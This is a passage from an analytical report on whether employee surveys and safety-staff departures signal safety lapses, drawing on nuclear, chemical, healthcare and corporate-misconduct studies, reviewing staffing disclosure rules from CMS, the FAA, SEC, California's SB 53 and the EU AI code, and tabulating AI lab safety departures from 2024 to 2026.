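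The workers' accident rate was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. Morrow and colleagues conclude that it is less relevant to safety culture than the other measures. That may be too strong for the second year, when a correlation of −0.26 counted as significant and −0.25 did not. Still, the survey asked about nuclear safety, and its results correlated with how the reactor ran at least as well as with injuries. This is some evidence against the worry that safety climate predicts only slips and falls.

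Some of the other links are weaker evidence than they seem, because NRC inspectors decide which findings suggest wider weaknesses. Those rows therefore partly compare staff opinions with inspectors' opinions. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests because they depend less on judgement. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 63 sites. A correlation of −0.30 in a sample that size is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.51.

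Morrow and colleagues also didn't check whether the survey predicted anything that a site's past record didn't. Staff at a plant with frequent shutdowns may give it poor scores, and the plant may keep having shutdowns for the same reasons as before. The NRC's earlier research had found that past performance was the most consistent predictor of future performance, so an outsider who already knew a plant's record might have learned little from the survey.

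Some questions predicted safety concerns much better than others. Sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more concerns reported to the NRC, both in the same year (−0.41) and in the next (−0.48). Answers about personal responsibility predicted hardly anything, because nearly everyone agreed that raising concerns was their job (the average was 6.54 out of 7). An AI lab would probably learn just as little by asking staff whether they cared about safety. It would do better to ask what their managers and colleagues do.

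### Leaks and fires at chemical sites

In *Leading and lagging* (2010), Payne, Bergman and colleagues looked more directly at process safety, the kind that failed at Texas City. They surveyed staff at a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. About 51% of 16,000 employees responded, and the researchers could match 7,728 respondents at 62 sites with company records of leaks, fires and property damage. They compared the answers to 12 questions with incidents in the year before the survey and the year after.

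They concluded that process safety climate is both a leading and a lagging indicator, but their tables support this only weakly. Of the 288 correlations in the tables, 15 are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 14. For incidents after the survey, which matter most to a forecaster, five of 144 correlations are significant, and chance would produce about seven.

The results may not be pure luck, though. All 15 correlations were in the expected direction, and 14 of them came from just two questions, about whether the site did routine housekeeping well and whether it promptly corrected health and safety problems. The strongest was −0.44, between good housekeeping and minor fires or explosions the following year. But the researchers apparently didn't adjust the incident counts for site size, and large sites may be both untidier and more prone to fires.

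Payne and colleagues suggest that ordinary workers can't always tell whether equipment is well maintained, but can see at a glance whether anyone looks after the workplace. If so, surveys work best when they ask about things the respondent can observe. Many people at an AI lab couldn't judge whether a test for dangerous abilities is sound, but they might know whether problems found before the last launch were fixed.

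Sites where staff said that operators could shut down equipment when a safety device failed had no fewer incidents than other sites, which doesn't fit the popular idea that this authority improves safety. Payne and colleagues think this may be because workers at nearly all the sites felt able to act, leaving too little variation to detect an effect. But answers to this question varied more between sites than answers about housekeeping did, so that explanation isn't very convincing.

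A British study suggests otherwise. In *Human resource management practices and organizational injury rates*, Turner, Barling and Dawson (2021) examined 49 single-site organisations. Independent observers visited each one and rated five practices: careful hiring, extensive training, performance appraisal, high pay relative to competitors, and empowerment, which roughly means giving workers more say over their work. The researchers then obtained injury rates for the next two years from a national regulator. After adjusting for industry risk, organisation size and the other practices, they found that only empowerment predicted fewer injuries.

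High pay should help an employer keep its staff, but it did not predict safety here. With only 49 organisations, however, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from pay or training. It also measured injuries, whereas Payne and colleagues measured leaks and fires. The observers judged empowerment themselves instead of asking staff. Together, the two studies do not establish whether giving workers authority prevents larger accidents.

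### Do poor answers come before harm or after it?

Accidents can also worsen a safety climate, so *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the climate survey from those that counted them before it. Safety climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, across 11 results covering about 450 work groups, sites or organisations. Its correlation with earlier injuries was −0.29, across ten results covering 251 such units.

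Safety climate scores seem to reflect past injuries slightly better than they predict future ones, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so the reverse could be true. The safer conclusion is that poor scores are partly a reaction to earlier harm. Companies with a poor climate may also hide more of their injuries, which would make the link between climate and later injuries look weaker than it is.

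Beus and colleagues also found that surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. A survey can go out of date when managers or equipment change, and AI labs reorganise often. Earlier injuries were more closely related to a group's average answer than to individual answers (−0.29 against −0.16). Averaging removes some of the differences that come from people's temperament and experience. One insider's gloomy account of a lab may therefore be a weaker guide than the average view of 50 colleagues, unless the insider saw something the others did not.

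These figures weaken the inference from departures. The earlier estimate of a 0.16 correlation between departures and lapses was based on an assumed correlation of 0.4 between culture and lapses. Replacing 0.4 with 0.24 lowers the estimate to about 0.10, which means departures account for only about 1% of the variation in lapses. Questionnaires don't capture all of a culture, so the true correlation between culture and harm may be higher than 0.24, but it would have to be much higher for departures to be a good predictor.

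### Anonymous reviews that anyone can read

Outsiders rarely see internal surveys, but they can read anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, used these reviews to predict corporate misconduct. They found which words were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They then turned the word counts into a risk index and tested it on other companies.

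In 2012, four years before the American bank Wells Fargo was caught opening two million fake accounts, a reviewer complained of colleagues' "unethical" reporting there and said that everyone lied about their numbers. That reviewer and two others who mentioned sales targets still gave the bank four or five stars. People don't always recognise the warning signs they describe, which may be why the text of such reviews was more useful than the ratings.

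The review text improved accuracy slightly. Suppose someone picks at random one company that repeatedly broke the law and one that did not. According to the online appendix to *Tone at the Bottom*, a model that included the review text would rank the offender as riskier 81.7% of the time. Without the text, it would do so 80.0% of the time, because it still had data on each company's size, industry, finances, press coverage and past violations. For violations that employees can easily see, such as underpayment of wages, the text raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.2%. For crimes, the improvement could have been due to chance.

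Campbell and Shang found the text of Glassdoor reviews most useful for longer-term predictions about companies with little history of violations, a description AI labs may seem to fit because they are young and have short regulatory records. The researchers had reviews of more than 4,000 public companies to learn from, according to *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, a blog post about the research, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs. The 67 kinds of violation in the data include breaches of nuclear and workplace safety, but also tax offences, payday lending abuses and work visa violations. Words that reveal sales pressure at a bank may mean nothing at a lab, and nobody has recorded enough lapses at labs to find out which words would predict them.

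It also matters who writes the reviews. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that employees' ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during financial misconduct. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the same state as the headquarters and those more likely to be managers, who presumably knew more. Reviews by an AI lab's recruiters or sales staff may similarly reveal little about how it tests its models. And once companies know that investors are watching reviews for signs of trouble, they will have more reason to encourage flattering ones.

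### Surveys of AI lab employees

No public survey of AI lab staff is comparable to the nuclear one. The most relevant attempt is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns. With Coventry University, it designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and the channels for disclosing them. As of June 2026, the report on the survey had not yet come out.

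Even a good report would have limits. AIWI invites volunteers instead of drawing a random sample from a staff list, so it can't calculate a response rate in the usual sense. Worried employees may be more likely to answer a survey from a whistleblowing group, but the most frightened may stay away, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by controlling how it recruits people and asking questions that only insiders could answer. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, so the results are unlikely to show outsiders whether one lab has a better safety climate than another.

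In an earlier AIWI survey, every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand and act on their concerns, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. AIWI's *Publications* page repeats this result without giving the number of respondents or the response rate, and a unanimous answer often means that a sample is small or like-minded. The question was also about government, and an employee could distrust officials while thinking that their own lab is careful.

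Petitions are even harder to interpret. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. The signatories included senior executives, so signing was hardly a complaint about one's own management. A lab with many signatories might have unusually worried staff, or staff who feel free to sign.

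Other sources don't measure staff views on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, includes a survey about whistleblowing policies and safety teams, but the companies answer it, not their staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI some credit on risk culture because the company's published safety framework, unlike the others, mentions surveying employees. However, the quoted passage is about asking staff to predict advances in AI, which has little to do with safety climate.

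Labs could run proper surveys themselves, and some may already do so privately, but getting honest answers would take some care. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers because of confidentiality agreements, or because a successful launch raises the company's value. Among other remedies, it recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews. Some companies may also not welcome questions from outsiders. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a whistleblowing campaign that involved that company's employees.

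### How surveys compare with departures

Suppose an outsider ranks 100 organisations by survey scores that have a correlation of −0.30 with the following year's problems, which is typical of the nuclear results. In a simple model, about 30 of the 50 with the worse scores would have more problems than the median, against 20 of the 50 with the better scores. If the outsider ranked them by turnover instead, and the correlation were the 0.063 found between nurse turnover and deaths in English hospitals, the split would be about 26 to 24.

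This comparison is biased against turnover. The hospital researchers removed lasting differences between hospitals, while the nuclear researchers did not remove differences between plants, such as age and finances. The hospital figures were also monthly, which makes them noisier. None of these studies measured both surveys and departures in the same organisations over the same years, which a fair test would require. Staff reports are probably the better guide, because staff are asked about safety directly, while people leave jobs for many other reasons, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

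Even a nuclear regulator with the survey results would not have learned much from a below-average score. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 30 to 20, or 1.5, so such a score would raise a plant's chance of an unusually bad year from 50% to 60%. A very low score would be more informative. Outsiders to AI labs therefore lack a warning that would be moderately useful but not reliable.

Departures also don't show what the people who stay think. If three members of a safety team of 20 resign, a survey could show whether the other 17 share their concerns or think they were mistaken. Repeated surveys could show whether things were already getting worse before anyone left. Reporting safety staff's answers separately would keep them from being averaged with those of a large, contented sales department.

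Surveys can also mislead when critics leave. In the earlier example, eight critics resign from a safety team of 20. If they rated the lab's safety climate at 2 out of 5, and their colleagues and replacements rate it at 4, the average rises from 3.2 to 4.0 although the lab is no safer. Someone who saw only the survey would think that safety had improved, and would need the record of departures to see why the average rose.

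## What must companies already report about staff changes?

The record of who has left AI labs consists mostly of news stories and farewell posts. In several other industries, the law requires companies to report some staff changes. The table shows what four of those rules and the two best-known sets of rules for advanced AI would reveal if a head of safety left.

| Rules | Who must be told, and when | Is a head of safety covered? |
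|---|---|---|
| US nursing home ratings | The public, months later | The nearest equivalent, the director of nursing, counts as one nurse among many |
| US airline rules | The aviation regulator, within 10 days | Yes, by title |
| British nuclear site licences | The nuclear regulator, before major reorganisations | Yes, if the change could affect safety |
| US securities rules | The public, within four business days | Only if also a director or top executive |
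| California's SB 53 | Nobody | No |
| EU code of practice for AI | The EU's AI Office, if the lab's safety framework changes | Only indirectly |

### Nursing home ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees American nursing homes, rates each home from one to five stars. In July 2022 it added turnover among nurses and administrators to the rating, to inform families and encourage homes to improve their staffing (CMS, 2022). Homes had no new forms to fill in because they had been filing payroll data since 2016, according to CMS.

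CMS explained its reasons in *Nursing Home Staff Turnover and Weekend Staffing Levels* (2022). Homes with more stars had lower turnover on average, though the comparison did not adjust for other differences between homes. CMS suggested explanations, such as experienced nurses noticing sooner when a resident becomes ill, but argued that the link was valuable to consumers "regardless of the cause". That is reasonable for a family choosing a home, because turnover can be a useful warning sign even if it does no harm itself. It is a weaker argument for rewarding homes that retain staff, which helps residents only if turnover does some harm.

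CMS doesn't ask homes when or why anyone left. It works this out from the hours people were paid for, using rules set out in CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023):

1. A nurse or nurse aide counts only after working at least 120 hours in a 90-day period that begins with their first recorded workday.
2. Anyone who then works no hours for 60 days in a row has left, and the departure date is the last day they worked.
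3. The turnover rate is the number of periods of employment that ended during the year, divided by all the eligible periods.

CMS reports administrator turnover as the number who left. When it first published the figures, the national averages were 51.6% turnover for nursing staff and 1.1 departures for administrators, according to Provider's *New Staffing Measures Posted to Care Compare* (2022).

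CMS then turns these figures into points. It sorts homes into ten equal groups by turnover among all nursing staff. Homes in the group with the lowest turnover get 50 points, and those in the group with the highest get 5. CMS also scores turnover among registered nurses, who have more training than most of the other staff, separately in the same way. A home gets 30 points if no administrator left, 25 if one did and 10 if two or more did. Turnover is worth up to 130 of the 380 points for staffing, and the rest depend on how many hours of care staff provide.

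A home loses very few points when one administrator leaves. Suppose a home has 325 points and has kept its administrator. One departure would leave it with 320, just enough for five stars. A second would reduce it to 305, or four stars, and the home would also lose the boost that a five-star staffing score gives to its overall rating. Penalising repeated changes more heavily fits the evidence from Ohio.

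The rating measures administrator turnover separately, but CMS counts nursing directors among the registered nurses. In a home with ten registered nurses, losing the director therefore has the same effect on the score as losing any of the other nine. Yet in Ohio, changes of nursing director were a clearer warning than changes of administrator. A lab that published one turnover rate for all its safety staff would similarly hide the loss of its head of safety.

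### What CMS had to correct

Some of the first turnover figures counted departures that never happened. When a nursing home changed its payroll system and gave everyone a new identification number, its whole staff appeared to leave on the same day. CMS told homes to link the old and new numbers, and it discards the nurse turnover figures of any home that appears to lose all its nursing staff in one day.

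Other homes reported implausibly many administrators, when most homes have only one. At first CMS dropped the administrator measure for any home that reported five or more people working as administrators on at least 12 days over three quarters. In July 2023 it lowered the threshold to four days in any one quarter. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reported that CMS thought such high counts were probably errors.

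CMS also found that it was counting some new parents as departures, because American law gives many employees up to 12 weeks of parental leave, which is longer than the 60-day limit. CMS raised the limit to 90 days in July 2024, as its *Nursing Home Data and Care Compare Updates* (2024) explains.

Because CMS dropped bad turnover data from its ratings, a home could benefit from filing it. Suppose a home earned 200 of the 250 points for hours of care but only the minimum 20 for turnover. Its total of 220 would give it three stars. If its turnover data were unusable, CMS would scale the 200 points up to 304 out of 380, and the home would get four stars. CMS announced that from April 2024, homes that filed no staffing data or erroneous data would get the lowest possible turnover score.

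The figures also take months to appear. CMS needs an extra quarter of data to confirm that people have left, and homes have 45 days after each quarter to file. A nurse who leaves on 1 January can't appear in the figures before mid-August. The delay matters little to a family comparing homes, but a forecaster would usually want to know sooner.

### The staff who don't count

CMS publishes individual employees' records without their names, so outsiders can check its calculations. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (Petterson, Winter and colleagues, 2026) used these records to recalculate turnover without the 120-hour rule. By 2022–2023, about 45% of newly hired nursing staff worked too few hours to count, and including them raised average turnover by about 19 percentage points. Only 30% of homes stayed in the same tenth of the national ranking, and homes that relied heavily on contract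 workers were especially likely to look worse.

The official figures can still be useful. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.82, and with ten groups, a small change is enough to move a home into the next one. Petterson and colleagues conclude that CMS misses nearly half of turnover, but their 45% figure is the share of new hires that CMS leaves out. Counting those people made no difference to how well turnover predicted residents' health. Under either definition, higher turnover went with slightly worse results on most of the ten health measures.

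The choice of definition mainly affects which homes look unstable. Similarly, an AI lab could report low turnover while the contractors who test its models come and go every few weeks. A rule for labs would need to specify whether contractors count. Otherwise, the labs that use them most could look the most stable.

### Airlines

American airlines must notify their local Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office within 10 days of any change or vacancy in certain management posts. The federal rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, require each airline to have a full-time director of safety, directors of operations and maintenance, a chief inspector, and a chief pilot for each category of aircraft. The stated purpose of these posts is to ensure "the highest degree of safety".

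The rules don't require the airline to explain why someone left. FAA's *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012), guidance for inspectors that expired in 2013, called for a notice that identified the vacant post and explained how the airline would fill it. The airline could send a résumé to show that a replacement was qualified. The regulations set no limit on how long a post could stay empty, but the guidance called for a "reasonable" time and gave 10 to 60 days as the usual range.

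An airline's manual must also describe the duties and authority of each post. Outsiders would find a similar notice and manual from an AI lab useful. But the airline sends its notice to the regulator, and the rule doesn't require it to tell passengers or investors.

The reporting duty works because the law defines the posts first. If an airline could freely merge or rename the director of safety's job, it could abolish the post and have no vacancy to report. An airline that wants fewer or different posts must convince the FAA that it can operate just as safely without the required ones, while an AI lab can change its posts without such permission.

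### British nuclear sites

Operators of British nuclear sites have to examine reorganisations before they happen. Condition 36 of each site's licence requires the operator to have enough money and staff to run the site safely and to control any change to its structure or resources that might affect safety. The operator must grade each proposed change by its importance for safety and justify it in writing. The most significant proposals go to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which can order the operator to halt a change.

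The condition is meant to stop a site from cutting or moving people it needs. BP repeatedly reorganised Texas City without a formal assessment of this kind. The condition also covers internal moves like those at Macondo.

Unlike the airline rule, licence condition 36 doesn't list posts. Abolishing the head of safety's job, or moving the safety department under another manager, would plainly be a change of structure. A sudden resignation is different, because the operator didn't propose it and can't assess it in advance. The operator would still have to make sure the site had enough qualified people, but the condition doesn't require it to announce the resignation publicly.

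### Listed companies

American securities law gives the public faster news of departures, but only from the top of a company. A company with publicly traded shares must file a notice called Form 8-K within four business days when a director, the chief executive, the president, or the chief financial, accounting or operating officer leaves. The same rule covers "named executive officers", a group that includes the other highest-paid executives whose pay the company must disclose. The rule is meant to give all investors important news promptly.

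When one of these officers leaves, the company has to report the departure and its date but not the reason. The rules on directors are stricter. If an executive officer knows that a director resigned because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also file any letter the director wrote about it and give the director a chance to respond to the company's account. Before 2004, a company had to disclose the dispute only if the director asked in writing.

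A director can still keep a disagreement out of the notice by citing personal reasons, so a notice that mentions no disagreement is only weak evidence that there was none.

Companies must report more when they change auditors, including whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. They must also report any serious disagreements over accounting or the audit during roughly the previous two years, even if the two sides resolved them. The former auditor must then state in a letter whether it agrees with what the company reported, and the company must file that letter too. These rules help expose "opinion shopping", in which a company replaces an auditor who objects to its accounts with one who won't.

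Like an auditor, a head of safety checks other people's work and may object to something that managers want to release. But unlike an auditor's departure, a head of safety's departure requires a Form 8-K only if that person is also a director or one of the listed officers. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could therefore lose DeepMind's head of safety without filing anything. A lab whose shares aren't publicly traded normally doesn't have to file at all.

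### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Most of its publishing and reporting duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

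The framework must cover ten topics. The closest to staffing is "internal governance practices", meaning how the lab ensures it follows its own procedures. The law doesn't require a lab to name its head of safety, say how many safety staff it has or announce that any of them have left. A lab must also publish a report with each new model, but this covers the model and its risks and needn't mention staff.

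Outsiders could still learn of a departure indirectly. Suppose a lab's framework requires the head of preparedness to approve every launch. If the lab abolished that post, it would probably have to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days, because the law requires this for any material change. If the head of preparedness resigned and was replaced, the framework would stay the same and the lab would have nothing to publish. A lab could also avoid this disclosure by writing its framework to require approval from "senior leaders" rather than a specific post.

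Labs that break their own frameworks, or make materially false statements about following them, can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Some reports go only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. Neither report has to mention staff changes, and both are exempt from public records requests.

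California may require more. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the governor ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft recommendations by 16 November on compulsory independent checks, auditors embedded in AI companies and wider incident reporting. An embedded auditor could presumably notice that a safety team had shrunk, even if no rule required companies to report departures. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

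### The EU's code of practice

EU rules cover safety staff more fully. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act itself against these companies since 2 August 2026.

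Three provisions of the code concern how a company organises its safety work:

- **Responsibility:** The company must define who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks systemic risks. One way to meet this standard is to have an executive such as a chief risk officer monitor the risks, as long as that person doesn't also run research or product development.
- **Resources:** The people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.
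- **Risk culture:** The company must promote a healthy attitude to risk. The code's examples of good signs include staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys showing that they feel comfortable raising concerns.

The first provision could matter for a reorganisation like OpenAI's in July 2026, which put the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. The reorganisation doesn't show that OpenAI departed from the code, because someone else, such as its separate head of preparedness, could have the monitoring role.

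Companies must have a safety framework that describes how they allocate responsibility, and must send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also send any updates within five business days of confirming them. The code doesn't require them to report each departure or publish their staff surveys. The public gets at most a summary of the framework, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

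The AI Office may learn that a lab has moved responsibility from one post to another, but it won't necessarily learn that the person in the post has resigned. The office could ask, and a lab that had lost most of its safety staff might struggle to show that it still had enough. Outsiders would see little of what the lab tells the office.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws can make it safer for staff to explain what went wrong at a lab, but they don't require the lab to disclose anything about a departure.

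SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include journalists. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An engineer who noticed a danger but had no responsibility for safety might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

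Large developers must also give these safety employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. A lab's directors should therefore know much more than outsiders about why its safety staff are unhappy. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual report on the disclosures that reach the state, but it will contain only anonymous, combined information, so outsiders probably won't be able to tell which lab the complaints were about.

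The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects former workers and contractors as well as employees, and under some conditions people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. That could matter to someone who has resigned from a lab and wants to explain why.

American federal law has fewer rules specific to AI. Securities rules forbid companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the regulator. This would help a departing researcher who believed that a lab had misled investors about its safety work, but not one who thought the lab was careless yet honest with investors.

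## Who has left the AI labs, and what reasons did they give?

No law requires an AI lab to explain why its safety staff leave, so outsiders hear mainly from former staff who choose to speak and from journalists who find out about some of the others. People who leave quietly are mostly missing from the public record, whether they were content or frightened.

### Departures up to 2024

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI, formed the company in 2021, and have presented it as the more safety-minded lab ever since.

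The next large group left OpenAI in 2024. It included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. According to Lawfare, Leike wrote after resigning that the team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it almost as soon as the two men left. Leike joined Anthropic's safety staff, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever had also led the board's push to fire chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. He may have left as much because of that dispute as because of safety.

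Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI the same spring, told Fortune that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, were being "increasingly marginalized". Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded his team. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI.

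### Departures since 2025

The table lists prominent departures that became public between January 2025 and October 2026. It gives the month of the announcement where the leaving date is unclear. A dash marks a detail missing from the news reports.

| Date | Lab | Person and post | Reason given | Destination or successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 (announced Jan 2025) | OpenAI | Steven Adler, safety researcher | Alarm at the pace of AI development | Independent research and writing |
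| Aug 2025 | xAI | Igor Babuschkin, co-founder | To back AI safety research and start-ups | Founded an investment firm |
| Nov 2025 | Meta | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist | To pursue a different approach to AI | Founded a start-up |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI | Andrea Vallone, head of model policy | – | Joined Anthropic's alignment team |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research | Difficulty of letting values govern actions | Planned to study poetry |
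| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Zoë Hitzig, researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT | – |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Reorganisation | An executive over both research and safety took over |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | – | – |
| July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Alex Turner, safety researcher | Contract with the Pentagon | – |
| Summer 2026 | Google DeepMind | Bilal Chughtai, safety researcher | AI could kill everyone | Joined BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety |
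| Aug 2026 | Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Leadership shake-up | Koray Kavukcuoglu now heads the lab |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Joe Benton, safety researcher | AI companies need independent checks | Joining METR, which evaluates AI systems |
| Sept 2026 | Google DeepMind | Josh Engels, safety researcher | AI could do "immense harm" within five years | – |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon, researcher who trained models | Labs are racing irresponsibly | Left the industry |
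| Sept 2026 | Google | Robert O'Callahan, worked on AI chips | AI is advancing too fast | – |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers | Dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information | – |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | David Robinson, led the writing of safety reports | A "broken" culture | – |

Reports rarely name a successor, partly because most of the people who left were researchers whose positions weren't unique. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much knowledge a lab has lost. The loss may be minor if colleagues already understood a departing researcher's tests, but people seldom mention that in farewell posts.

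Coxon and O'Callahan both left over safety, but a turnover rate for safety teams would not include them because they were not safety staff. Their exits also took little safety knowledge out of their labs, so they matter mainly as testimony.

The best-known people to leave xAI and Meta left to start their own ventures. This is weak evidence of a good safety culture, because a lab with few safety staff has few people who could resign over safety.

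### February 2026

Two resignations in one week drew attention to safety staff early in 2026. *The Safety Exodus* reports that Sharma posted a two-page letter, warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises and describing how hard it was at Anthropic to "truly let our values govern our actions". Two days later Hitzig, who had helped shape OpenAI's pricing and early safety policies, announced her resignation in The New York Times and criticised the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

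Neither resignation is good evidence that AI companies are systematically dismantling their safety structures, though the article treats the timing as a sign of this. Sharma's letter was too vague for outsiders to tell which decisions it was about, and Hitzig mainly complained about advertising. The two also worked for different companies, and the leading labs employ thousands of people, so two critics will sometimes resign in the same week by chance.

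### Google DeepMind

Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that, in his view, lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. He had spent months urging stronger restrictions, according to Kanchwala in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, and about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal. He objected to a specific decision, but it concerned how a customer could use AI, so outsiders can learn little from his resignation about how carefully DeepMind tests its models.

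Chughtai and Engels were worried about AI in general. Chughtai feared that AI is advancing faster than research on how to align it, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. He was still optimistic that people could develop AI safely, and planned to work on that in his next job, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026). O'Callahan's team designed chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he had come to think this was bad for people. In his letter to colleagues, he also cited his Christian faith, as 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) reports.

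Many other people were leaving Google's AI teams at the time. The Week's *Google* (2026) called it an "exodus of AI talent", and Hassabis and four other AI leaders stepped down in August (Mark, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO and four other AI leaders step down*). If the safety researchers had not given their reasons, outsiders could easily have mistaken their exits for part of that exodus.

### A wave of announcements

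Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, and other former staff gave warnings within days, though some of them had left before his announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton explains that he had left two weeks earlier and had meant to write about it at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more immediately. Chughtai had left Google during the summer and spoke out on 14 September.

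Someone who counted farewell posts would therefore conclude that departures surged after Coxon's thread, even though some of those posts explained earlier departures. Forecasters should use the date a person left, for the same reason that they should date a lapse by when it happened.

### Why the kind of departure matters

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Fewer people will call a former employer reckless if it means giving up a large sum, so the sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though not that he was right.

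Outsiders can also learn less about Anthropic from his claims than the publicity suggested. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to criticise it less, but he criticised both companies equally.

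Benton likewise wrote that the problem was "not about one particular company". He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. If every lab is racing, a resignation over the race is a reason to worry about the whole industry, but it doesn't help an outsider decide which lab has the worst safety culture.

Some safety researchers move to a rival lab's safety team, as Leike and Vallone did when they left OpenAI for Anthropic. A steady flow from one lab to another would suggest that safety researchers think the second is a better place to do their work, but it could also mean that the second lab pays more or that people follow their friends. Researchers take their knowledge with them to the new lab, so the total risk from AI may hardly change.

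Benton's case is different because he went to an organisation that checks the labs from outside. If he does that work well, his departure could make Anthropic safer.

Engadget reported that Heidecke's post at OpenAI passed to an executive in charge of both research and safety. Outsiders can learn more from this reorganisation than from his exit.

A reorganisation can matter even if nobody leaves. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models. A count of departures would not include this change, although it affected far more people than any resignation in the table.

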